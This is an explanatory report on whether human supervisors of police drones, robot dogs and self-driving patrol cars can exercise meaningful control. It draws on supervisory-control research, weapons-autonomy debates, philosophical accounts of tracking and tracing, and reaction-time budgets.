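# Meaningful human control of supervised police robots

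## What is a supervised autonomous robot, and which ones do police use?

A supervised autonomous robot carries out a task by itself while a person, the supervisor, watches. The supervisor's job is to approve, correct or stop what the robot does. Police departments in the United States and elsewhere use or are testing drones that fly to emergency calls, four-legged robots that resemble dogs, wheeled patrol robots and, since late 2025, a patrol car meant to drive itself. Engineers, lawyers and campaigners have argued for decades, mostly outside policing, about how much a supervisor can really do.

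In a simple case, a patrol robot drives its own route through a shopping district, steering around pedestrians and sending video to a control room. An officer there has the robot on one of several screens. He does not steer it and rarely needs to touch the controls, but he can stop it. Dubai Police deployed a similar robot in October 2025 at Global Village, an entertainment complex. Observer reports that it moves through the crowds on its own and transmits all-round video to a control center. As for the screens, a new police information center in Boulder, Colorado, can show up to 225 camera feeds, along with the positions of patrol cars and officers, according to Denver7's *Boulder to use AI for non-emergency calls*.

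### Supervisory control

Engineers call that officer's job supervisory control, a term they used long before police had the robots. The standard account comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as an arrangement in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop. The computer closes a loop when it acts, senses the result and corrects its next action without waiting for a person. The patrol robot does this when it detects a pedestrian ahead, slows, measures the gap again and slows further.

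The term also has a looser sense, in which the computer turns a person's command into detailed actions without immediate feedback on their results. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that supervisors may be unable to tell the two apart, since they see and act only through the computer. They compare the arrangement to managing staff, where a manager gives general directions, the staff work out the details, and the manager gets a summary back. The comparison is good partly because it includes the arrangement's weakness, which is that a manager who relies on summaries knows only what they contain.

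The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps. For the patrol robot, an officer plans the route and hours, instructs the computer, monitors the patrol while making small adjustments, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the night to plan the next one better. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals, while the lessons feed back into planning only after a long delay. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the job as more intermittent than continuous, and as requiring more thinking than hand-eye coordination.

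Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. The operator is next to the door and sees the passenger directly, but a police supervisor may be miles from the robot, see the scene only through its cameras and have other screens to watch.

### From steering to leaving alone

The opposite of supervisory control is teleoperation, in which a person directly steers the robot's movements from a distance. Bomb-disposal robots mostly work this way, according to *Regulating Police Robots*, a 2023 legal survey by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari. Some of these robots automate small tasks, such as avoiding an obstacle that the operator has steered them towards or closing a gripper around an object. Many police drones are still teleoperated too. The police chief of Murfreesboro, Tennessee, told residents who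 feared a move to autonomous drones that pilots in the field fly all of the department's aircraft by hand, according to NewsChannel 5's *Murfreesboro police address concerns over expansion of drone technology*.

For robots that do more by themselves, the usual vocabulary comes from the debate over military weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by the part a person plays in selecting a target and delivering force. The same terms fit any action a police robot might take:

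- In the loop: the robot may not take the action until a person approves it.
- On the loop: the robot acts unless a person who is monitoring it stops it.
- Off the loop, which Human Rights Watch calls "out of the loop": the robot acts with nobody approving or monitoring at the time, within limits that people set beforehand.

If the officer does not respond, a robot with a person "in" the loop waits for approval, while a robot with a person "on" the loop carries on unless vetoed. Requiring approval is often safer, but an officer who approves everything the robot proposes adds very little. Human Rights Watch quote a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who supported autonomous weapons but still thought that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

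Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that it is effectively an out-of-the-loop weapon. The US Defense Department's directive on such weapons calls the on-the-loop kind a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the directive classes it as a type of autonomous weapon system. Although the two organizations disagree about much else, neither treats the presence of a supervisor as enough to make a weapon non-autonomous. Neither was writing about police, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the weapon being used in war.

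### One machine at several levels

It is tempting to ask which of these levels a given police robot belongs to. Usually the question has no answer, because the level belongs to a function and a robot has many functions. Isaacs and colleagues note that a single robot might be teleoperated on one task, navigate under supervision on another and patrol with no supervision on a third. An imaginary but unexotic patrol robot could have this arrangement:

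| Function | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | On the loop | The robot drives its route; an officer watching the video can halt it. |
| Picking out a person | In the loop | Software flags a possible match with a wanted person; nobody goes to the scene until an officer confirms it. |
| Speaking | Off the loop | The robot plays a recorded warning whenever someone enters a closed area; the department chose the words and the trigger in advance. |
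| Using force | Teleoperation | The robot has no automatic use of force; an officer would have to steer it and trigger any device by hand. |

A department could describe this machine as autonomous, as supervised or as remote-controlled, and each description would be true of some row.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide automation more finely in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, to give an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They separate gathering information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic. They also insist that automation changes what people do instead of merely replacing them. The line between analysis and decision is useful for police robots because a machine can leave every decision to an officer and still do nearly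 all the gathering and sorting of the information behind it.

### Patrol cars

The best-known American example, the Police Unmanned Ground vehicle, or PUG, also has the widest gap between how people describe it and what it has done. The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida unveiled it in October 2025, and its promoters call it the nation's first autonomous patrol car. Policing Lab, a Miami non-profit, donated the vehicle, and Perrone Robotics, a Virginia company, developed its robotic technology. The advertised equipment includes all-round cameras, thermal imaging, a license plate reader and a drone that launches from the car. In *When the patrol car drives itself*, police captain Katie Cardona describes a lone vehicle gliding through the streets at dawn as a guardian that never tires.

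WLRN's *Nation's first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* (2026) gives a more modest account. In January 2026 the Sheriff's Office said the car was not yet active in the field. During the pilot it goes out only in limited scenarios, with a trained officer driving, and it cannot pull over a vehicle or issue a ticket. In a later phase the car would steer and brake itself on preset routes, within a digitally mapped boundary and set speed limits, and an on-duty deputy could take over remotely. Surveillance was the function closest to working. The car was planned to stream live video to the command center and to officers on their way to a scene, and people would decide how to respond.

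Cardona describes a 12-month pilot that would measure response times, crime deterrence, officer safety and community trust, but WLRN reported that the pilot had no set end date. Twelve months after the launch, neither the Sheriff's Office nor Policing Lab appears to have published any results, so Cardona's statement that the car "has demonstrated the potential benefits" of such a patrol unit is hard to accept as it stands. The car's advertised plate reader may also be unavailable. CBS News' *Miami-Dade suspends its entire license plate reader program* reports that the sheriff stopped all of the county's plate reading after the governor ordered the cameras off state roads. The article does not mention the patrol car, but the suspension presumably covers its plate reader too.

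Raleigh, North Carolina, is at an earlier stage, with only a proposal so far. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (Wardwell and Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the city's police were exploring autonomous vehicles that would follow preset downtown routes and stream live video to the department's crime center. The vehicles and crime center would correspond to the robot and control room in the opening example.

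### Drones that arrive before the officers

Supervised autonomy is much further along in drones. In a "drone as first responder" program, a drone waits on a rooftop or in a dock, flies to the scene of an emergency call and sends video to an operator and to the officers on their way. Police in Chula Vista, California, started the first such program in 2018, and Isaacs and colleagues counted more than 16,000 calls answered by 2023. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* reports that Chula Vista now sends automated drones ahead of officers even on routine 911 calls.

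The division of labor varies by city. In Orlando, Florida, a drone can lock onto coordinates and follow a vehicle automatically, and pilots in the crime center can take control with a mouse and keyboard or a game controller, according to Reyes in *‘Keep our community safe'*. The police chief said the drones do not use facial recognition. Knoxville, Tennessee, has announced semi-autonomous drones in 12 docks around the city, without facial recognition or plate readers. The department chooses which calls merit a drone. It expects the drones to reach nearly any part of the city within 90 seconds, according to its website, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *New semi-autonomous 911 drones will reach nearly all of Knoxville*.

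Across these programs, the machine does most of the flying, while people choose what to follow and handle everything on the ground. The decision to launch is less settled. Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, has told customers he envisions software that analyzes incoming 911 calls and automatically recommends sending a drone. This is a vendor's plan, and a recommendation still leaves a person in the loop, but the machine's role would begin before anyone has looked at the scene.

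A US drone pilot must ordinarily keep the aircraft in sight, so an agency that wants to fly one across town from a desk needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA now has a faster waiver process for public safety agencies, covering flight beyond the pilot's line of sight and, with safety measures, over people and moving vehicles. Using FAA records, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received these waivers between April 2025, when the process changed, and February 2026. DroneXL (2026) observed that this ten-month total exceeded the total for the previous seven years or so, which an FAA representative put at 976.

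The figure includes fire departments and other emergency services as well as police. Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026) states that an agency with a waiver may have no program. Adding 976 to 1,000 would be a mistake, because one number counts waivers and the other counts agencies, and an agency could be included in both. The safest reading is that more than 1,000 American agencies had permission, and that the number of police departments using it was smaller.

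The same rules are reducing the number of people assigned to each drone. At the end of 2024, police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received permission to fly without a dedicated observer on a rooftop, according to Government Technology's *FAA Flexible Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders*. Skydio has since obtained an approval that DroneXL (2026) describes as the step from one pilot with one drone to one pilot with several. However, Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the regulator still judges such requests from public safety agencies case by case.

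There is little evidence on what the drones achieve, and most of it comes from the police departments. Orlando's police say that over more than 900 flights, their drones arrived before officers 43% of the time and provided useful information in 92% of cases, but the police collected these figures themselves and decided what counted as useful. A more independent February 2026 study from the Criminal Law and Justice Center at the University of California, Berkeley, cited by CalMatters, found that the drones can shorten response times. It found no evidence that they reduce police shootings, lower the overall use of force or help to resolve more cases.

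### Robot dogs, patrol robots and machines abroad

The New York and Los Angeles police departments have acquired Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. An operator can steer a robot like this, send it somewhere and watch, or set it to patrol, so an onlooker can't tell by sight how much of the work a person is doing. In Britain, Nottinghamshire police are testing a robot dog in armed sieges and hostage scenarios. Observer reports that the robot goes in first to assess conditions and that officers make every decision about force.

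New York's police also announced that a K5, a wheeled robot made by Knightscope, would patrol Times Square and its subway station autonomously. Some robots of this kind use software to detect predefined events, such as an open window or a person in a restricted area. The robot watches the area and does the initial sorting, and a human decides whether to respond.

Most public information in English about police robots in Dubai and China is secondhand. Observer mentions a robot that began directing traffic at a busy intersection in Wuhu, in eastern China, in January 2026, but not who can stop it or how. Singh, in *Humanoids in uniform*, reports Chinese police humanoids that patrol public areas and help with plate recognition, and Dubai robots that assist tourists and take complaints. He also repeats a Dubai government plan to make a quarter of its security force robotic by 2030, but this plan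 isn't evidence of what the current robots can do. Isaacs and colleagues describe an earlier Chinese "road patrol robot" that identifies traffic violations and the drivers who commit them. If that description is accurate, the robot was already doing some enforcement work.

### "Robots observe, humans decide"

The industry's answer to these worries is that "robots observe, humans decide", a principle that, according to Observer, developers and operators have reached independently from Dubai to New York. The principle is mostly right about who decides on force. Isaacs and colleagues found that police had rarely used robots for force, and people made the decision when Dallas police killed a gunman in 2016 with explosives on a bomb-disposal robot. But the Dallas robot did more than observe, and police abroad have also used robots fitted with pepper spray and tear gas. This seems to conflict with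 Observer's claim that today's police robots are deliberately unarmed.

The slogan fits ordinary patrol less well. Observer says that the robots "do not make a single decision on their own", but a few paragraphs later it describes the Dubai robot moving independently through crowds. A heavy machine among pedestrians has to choose a path and a speed many times a minute, and nobody in the control room approves each choice. Most of these choices are minor, but a bad one could cause the robot to hit someone.

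A robot's observations can also affect how police respond. Observer gives the example of a robot that comes across a person lying on the sidewalk at 3 a.m., who might be the victim of an assault, unconscious or drunk. The article uses it to show why a human should choose the response, and that seems right. But if the officer has several feeds open and relies on the robot's alerts, the software must first classify the scene as worth attention. If it misses the scene, no human decides what to do, because nobody knows there is a decision to make. False alarms matter too. Denver7 quotes a Boulder police commander on a case in which officers established that a person had no firearm, which "drastically changed" their response. He was praising the technology, reasonably enough, but wrong information about a weapon could escalate a response.

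The slogan also does not bind police departments. In 2022, San Francisco approved a policy allowing robots equipped to use force, and withdrew it only after a public backlash.

The largest omission concerns the human supervisor. "Humans decide" is true only if a person is watching the right screen, understands what it shows and has time to act. Sheridan and Hennessy doubted the first two conditions in 1984. They wrote that a supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once, and might fail to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information.

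*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) identifies two purposes that a human serves in an automated system. The person can notice and correct misbehavior, and can be held accountable afterwards. Accountability requires little more than a record of who was on duty, but correcting misbehavior requires what researchers call meaningful human control, in which people understand and can influence what the machine does as well as answer for it.

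Suppose the patrol robot from the beginning turns towards a child who has run out between two parked cars. The officer is formally in control throughout, because he has the authority to stop the robot, the training and a working button. But he is watching a fight on another screen, and by the time he looks back the robot has hit the child.

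## When does human control count as meaningful?

The officer whose robot hit the child was formally in control of it, but his control was not meaningful. Most of the theory of meaningful human control concerns weapons and automated cars, and not all of it applies to police robots on city streets.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36, a UK non-governmental organization, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy towards autonomous weapons. It wanted such control "over individual attacks", so approving a whole operation and leaving the rest to the machine would not have been enough. By May 2014 the phrase was a major theme of United Nations talks on these weapons, according to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015).

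The term "meaningful human control" was appealing partly because it left so much open. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for diplomats, the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 write that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that people still have to define the concept together. They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, is not exercising control in any substantive sense.

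Roff and Moyes's premise about the button is the more useful of their two for police, because it applies even when the robot waits for permission. Suppose software flags a passerby as a possible match with a wanted person, and the officer taps "confirm" without looking closely, as he has done forty times that night. He is in the loop, but by Roff and Moyes's standard nobody controls the decision, and adding a second confirmation button would not change this.

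Roff and Moyes list what would improve human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting. Someone must act while that information is current and have a chance to intervene in time, and people must be accountable to a certain standard. "In time" could mean picoseconds or days, depending on the technology, and Roff and Moyes accept that another machine may have to intervene in very fast systems. They spread these duties across design and training beforehand, the use itself, and accountability afterwards, so a department can't assign them all to whoever is on shift.

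Horowitz and Scharre drew up a shorter list of requirements after looking at how militaries use existing weapons. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, and they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and its operators trained, for effective control. Horowitz and Scharre think a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range can meet this standard, even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide, knows the target only through sensors and processors, and leaves computers to steer the missile. This suggests that a police supervisor could also have meaningful control from a distance, through cameras. The comparison is limited, though, because the supervisor has several feeds to watch while the pilot is attending to one decision.

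### Tracking and tracing

These lists describe what helps control without explaining what it is. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, try to explain it using "guidance control", an idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this view, people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. Someone who would put down a knife on seeing a good reason to do so has this control, unlike someone having a seizure. The theory does not require people to perform every movement themselves, so it can extend to what they do through a machine.

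Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions from it, both necessary:

- Tracking: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and recognize their own moral responsibility for it.

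In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare tracking to a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature but does not respond to humidity. Likewise, a system that tracks human reasons changes its behavior when, and only when, those reasons change.

Suppose a patrol robot is standing at the entrance to an alley when someone fires shots in the square. A man uninvolved in the shooting runs for the alley, and the robot rolls across and blocks him.

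Checking tracking means asking which reasons matter and whether the robot would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. People should be able to escape gunfire, which is a reason to leave the alley open. If the gunman were in the alley, that would be a reason to close it. Suppose the department has set the robot to close exits whenever it detects someone running during an alarm. The robot would block the man wherever the danger was, and it would block a running child too. Tracking fails because the robot responds to running rather than to the location of the danger. Tracing can still hold, because the sergeant who wrote the rule may know that the robot cannot tell a suspect from a bystander and may accept responsibility for the rule and its results.

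In a variant of this case, the gunman is in the alley and the robot runs different software. It blocks the man because its software has learned to keep people away from danger, and it would have let him through if the gunman had moved off. The tracking condition is met, and the robot may have saved the man's life. But the blocking function came with a software update. The officer on duty thinks the robot only films, the department never agreed to anything more, and the vendor's engineers cannot say what triggers the blocking. Nobody has the understanding that tracing requires. This matters despite the good result, because the next night the same software might block the exit from a burning shop, and nobody would know to expect it.

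Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply the tracking condition to the people and the machine together, so the robot need not do all the tracking itself. An officer who sees the bystander and moves the robot can make up for a crude rule. This is the best argument for having a supervisor, but it holds only if the officer acts in time.

Tracing is a weaker condition than a police department should want. It requires only one person with the right understanding, who could be an engineer in another state who isn't monitoring the robot when it moves. The officer on duty might understand nothing. The difficulty with tracking is deciding whose reasons count, since the officer wants a suspect contained and a bystander wants to get out. Researchers on automated driving arrange such reasons by their distance from the machine, from a driver's immediate intentions to society's norms. This helps to sort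 the reasons, but somebody still has to decide which should take priority.

### Turning the theory into requirements

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who include van den Hoven, try to give engineers something more concrete. They propose four properties, which would look roughly like this for the robot in the alley:

- It has an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated car can work, such as certain roads and weather. The moral version adds what the machine ought to do. The robot can block an alley, and the department must write down whether it may.
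- People and machine have compatible pictures of the situation. The officer's screen should not show a robot on patrol while the robot is closing an exit.
- A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who know that they are morally responsible.

An auditor could ask a department for evidence of each property. The properties come from reasoning, with an automated car and a hiring system as illustrations. They are therefore proposals, and there is no evidence yet that machines built this way do less harm.

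*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) comes closer to measurement. It reviews work on defense, driving and healthcare, then sets out a framework that applies to any autonomous system and includes people far from the controls, such as designers and regulators. The closest thing to a test in the review is earlier work by Calvert and colleagues, who broke an automated driving system into parts, including driver, vehicle and traffic, and assessed how far each person involved could exert meaningful control. The result is a score for tracing. A similar score might show that one police control room is better than another, but not what score is high enough. Roff and Moyes expected that problem and said that where to draw the line would be a political decision.

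A December 2025 chapter by Liu and Xu, *Human-controllable AI*, treats meaningful control as a combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. They would give humans more authority as risk rises. Software could decide alone on routine tasks such as data entry, would need supervision for moderate-risk tasks such as content moderation, and would only support human decisions in autonomous weapons and surgical robots. They also say that when a doctor disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, the system must let the doctor change it and then act on the change. Police could easily run a similar test by overruling a robot during a quiet period and checking whether it follows the command. The risk tiers are harder to apply to police robots, because a low-risk task such as driving through a shopping district can suddenly become dangerous if a child runs in front of the robot.

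### Different control for different uses

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, argue that it is a mistake to look for one level of control that suits every weapon. They reject a Dutch proposal that commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage. They also reject a ban on all autonomy, which would cover missile defenses that hardly anyone objects to. Under any arrangement, they argue, people must catch the machine's errors, be accountable in court, and make the decisions that affect others' lives, bodies and property.

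They would write the details as if-then rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, including whether it learns or loiters. The "then" part picks one of five levels of control:

| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets; a person chooses | By default |
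| 3 | Software selects a target; a person must approve | Agreed exceptions, such as targets chosen during planning |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks; a person can veto | Agreed exceptions, only for defense against objects |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never |

States would have to agree on every exception, and any weapon that no exception covers gets the strict default.

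That default is probably the most useful part for police, even though it comes from weapons law. Under a similar policy, a patrol robot could drive around a locked, empty parking lot with an officer able to halt it, if someone had written a rule for that case. The blocking function that arrived with an update would have no rule, so the robot could not use it until a person chose to. The exceptions transfer less well, because almost everyone a police robot meets is a civilian. Amoroso and Tamburrini relax control over attacks on people only where no civilians are present, as on the high seas or in deserts.

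### Human oversight as computation

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models human control using the "oracle machine" from the mathematics of computation. This abstract computer can pause, send a query to an outside source, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. If T is the machine and the function f represents the person's answers, together they compute T<sup>f</sup>. Whether the person's control is meaningful then depends on how much the result can change with f.

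A question counts as a "real query" only if the computation branches there and the branches do not all have the same possible outputs. Asking an officer to choose between two routes that end in the same report would not qualify. Chiodo and colleagues use real queries to separate three kinds of set-up:

- In trivial monitoring there are none. The person can stop the machine but cannot otherwise change its output. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function that does not depend on the person.
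- In endpoint action there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction: the machine turns the whole problem into a single question.
- In involved interaction there are several, possibly without limit, and the machine works on each answer before asking again. This is a Turing reduction.

A route planner, for example, could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or take the driver's input throughout, starting with the destination.

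Chiodo and colleagues class accepting or rejecting a single route as trivial monitoring. This puts an officer who must approve a robot's only proposal (in the loop) in the same class as an officer who can only halt the robot (on the loop). The classification leaves out what happens if the officer does nothing, which may be the most important fact about a heavy machine in a crowd. It also counts an emergency stop as producing no output, which suits a loan application better than a robot that stops across a fire exit. Chiodo and colleagues do accept that stopping a machine is a crucial safety role, so "trivial" doesn't mean "useless" here.

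Set-ups that look mathematically equivalent can also be very different to use. A machine could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with one menu listing every combination of answers, but the menu would have more than a million entries (2<sup>20</sup>).

Chiodo and colleagues therefore add a list of failures, based partly on ethics consultations with startups, and sort them into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Trivial monitoring is especially prone to human failures, including fatigue and a lack of courage to press stop. Endpoint action depends heavily on whether the person can understand what the screen shows at one moment. Involved interaction gives people the most power, but roles can blur, and many small exchanges can hide that little has changed.

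They apply the list to a fatal 2018 crash, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian, and find failures in all five categories. "Human error" would describe only one of these, which is that the driver was looking down. The software also misclassified the pedestrian, the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, the set-up in the car allowed the driver to watch a video, and the law later held her liable and not the company.

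The paper's boldest claim is that explainability and responsibility conflict. Involved interaction splits one opaque computation into smaller steps separated by questions that people can read, which makes the result easier to explain. But the longer the chain of questions and answers, the harder it is to tell which answer caused a harm. With endpoint action, an investigator can quickly identify the person who approved the result, but may learn little about how the machine produced it.

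Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. That seems too strong, because their mathematics defines the set-ups but does not prove the trade-off. If the machine is deterministic and keeps a full log, an investigator can rerun it with one answer changed. This helps only up to a point, since the machine may then ask a question the officer never answered, and nobody can rerun the events on the street. The clarity of endpoint action is also less valuable than it sounds, because the officer who tapped "confirm" is easy to identify but may have had no control by Roff and Moyes's standard.

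### Is the term too vague to enforce?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that only appears to solve the problem. Ten years later, Liu and Xu still report no universally accepted definition and describe the concept as mainly academic. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) aims to resolve an ambiguity in the concept. Diplomats have tried a different wording, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but this seems no easier to measure.

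"Meaningful human control" is too vague to enforce on its own. If a police department promises it and says no more, an inspector cannot tell whether the promise has been broken. Courts have made other vague terms enforceable, such as "reasonable" suspicion and "reasonable" force, by working out what they require over many cases. Meaningful human control has no comparable history, so a department would have to define it itself. It could set how many robots one officer may watch, how much warning the officer must get and how quickly a stop command must work. An inspector can check all of these without resolving the philosophical debate about what makes control meaningful.

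### Can people control a robot that nobody is watching?

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026) of Hamburg University of Technology argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon that operates off the loop. He regards the demand for control over each attack as a disguised ban, since no such weapon could satisfy it.

Wood argues that people can exercise control over a weapon before it is used. Those who deploy it choose its hardware, where and when it operates, and what its sensors must detect before it fires. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Commanders who know this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood calls such a system "will-extending" because it carries out a decision a person has already made. With a "will-offloading" system, people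 adopt the system's recommendations in place of their own judgment. An analyst who approves every strike on software's advice may therefore have less control than a commander who can no longer intervene after deploying a weapon.

Wood also denies that control requires tracking. His thermostat keeps the office at 72°F and cannot detect that a visiting colleague with a medical condition needs it warmer. If Wood forgets to adjust it, he has been careless with a device he controls. This seems right about the thermostat, but it doesn't show that anyone controls what happens to the colleague. Wood accepts a similar distinction when he says that people who fire blindly into the air control the gun but not where each bullet lands. People nearby would care more about where the bullets land than about who controls the gun.

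Amoroso and Tamburrini had already argued that limits set beforehand are rarely enough, because conditions change after launch. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar, long enough for the enemy to move a radar next to a school. Amoroso and Tamburrini make an exception where the limits are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target. Wood says that responsible use requires narrow limits of place and time. In practice the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, and they differ mainly over how narrow the limits must be.

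Several of Wood's premises apply to policing. He requires deployers to understand what their machine can and cannot do, and police departments can require the same. He excludes machines that keep learning in the field, and a department could exclude them in its purchase contracts. His argument also fits a robot that plays a recorded warning in a closed area, since making an officer approve every announcement would be silly. His warning about will-offloading applies too, for example to software that recommends launching a drone.

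Wood's assumption of good faith applies only partly to police. He says that assuming bad actors means assuming that no rules will matter. Police rules, however, mostly have to work for departments that mean well but are short of staff or too ready to believe a vendor.

Only Wood's premises about the battlefield fail when applied to policing. His commanders can choose a time and place with few civilians, while a patrol robot is in the shopping district because the public is there. Some police tasks do resemble his case, such as searching a sealed warehouse or approaching a suspected bomb inside a cordon. His commanders also have targets that sensors can recognize, since tanks are heavy and loud, but no sensor reading of a running man shows whether he is the gunman or is fleeing from him. Wood also compares his weapon to a grenade that a soldier throws at enemies in a building, knowing that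 civilians might be inside. A police department could hardly defend a patrol robot that injured bystanders by saying that it had expected those injuries.

Wood's case therefore supports off-the-loop police robots where they have little effect on anyone or where no members of the public are present, but it does not justify letting a robot decide on its own whom to block in an alley.

### Four questions for a supervisor

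What these theories require of the person on duty can be put as four questions. They overlap with conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 and that Chiodo and colleagues cite, though Sterz and colleagues also ask whether overseers have the self-control to act on their judgment and intentions that fit the job. Because a robot can work at several levels at once, an inspector should ask the questions about each function separately:

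1. Does the supervisor know enough? He needs to understand the scene, what the robot is about to do and where its software tends to fail.
2. Does he have time? The warning must come early enough for him to look, decide and act before the harm.
3. Does he have the power to change the outcome? A stop button is not enough if the robot ignores it, or if stopping is itself dangerous.
4. Does he answer for it? He should know beforehand what he is responsible for, and it should be no more than he can control. The officer whose robot hit the child may well have to answer for the injury, although he did not know about the danger until it was too late to act.

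## Does a supervisor have time to stop a fast robot, or several at once?

The officer was watching a fight on the second screen and looked back too late to protect the child. Even if he had been watching the right screen all along, he could have stopped the robot in time only if the danger had been visible for longer than it takes to see it, understand it and get a command to the wheels.

### The time budget

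The time budget is the time between the first visible sign of an error and the last moment when anyone can still prevent the harm. Within that time, the video has to reach the control room, and the officer has to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do. The command then has to reach the robot, and the robot has to stop.

Suppose a patrol robot is 6 m from a person and rolling at 3 m/s, a gentle jog, when it first visibly turns the wrong way. It will reach the person in 2 seconds. The times in this table are illustrative and do not come from measurements:

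| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Video delay | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Noticing | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Understanding | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Deciding | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Command delay | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Stopping | 0.5 | 3.6 |

The officer needs 3.6 seconds to stop the robot but has only 2. When the robot hits the person, the officer is still interpreting the video, which is 0.3 seconds old and does not yet show the collision. This calculation slightly overstates the stopping distance because the robot slows as it brakes, but the robot would still need about 10 m to stop. Removing both network delays would only reduce the total to 3 seconds.

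At 1 m/s, a slow walk, the same 6 m gives a budget of 6 seconds, which leaves the officer 2.4 seconds to spare. This holds only if the person stands still. If a child runs at 3 m/s towards a robot moving at this speed, the gap closes in 1.5 seconds. A department that calculates the budget from the robot's speed alone will therefore overestimate the time the officer has to protect the people it should worry about most.

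### Late approvals and late vetoes

If a supervisor runs out of time to respond, a robot that needs approval waits, while one that is only subject to a veto carries on. Approval is hardly practical for movement, though, because a robot that picks a path many times a minute cannot stop and ask each time. The person supervising its driving therefore has only a veto, which has no effect if it comes too late.

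Requiring a supervisor's approval works for separate acts, such as sending officers to a person the software has flagged. If nobody answers in time, the robot does nothing, which is harmless unless something depended on the action. Such delays did damage in San Francisco, where a fleet of robotaxis stopped in the streets to wait for answers.

A person can also approve an action that the machine had held back from taking. Philip Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a Waymo robotaxi that drove through a red light in January 2024 because a remote operator had given it a wrong command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car, though nobody reported an injury. In a second case, described in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo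 car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. Neither account attributes the mistake to haste, but an officer with several robots waiting for an answer has a reason to say yes quickly.

### How long people take to step in

There appear to be no published timings of police supervisors stopping robots. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how quickly people take over from a car that drives itself. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 of these studies. In each one, the drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals until an alarm or a hazard required them to act. The take-over time runs from that alarm or hazard to when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It therefore covers the noticing, understanding and deciding in the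 table above, but not the network delays or the stopping.

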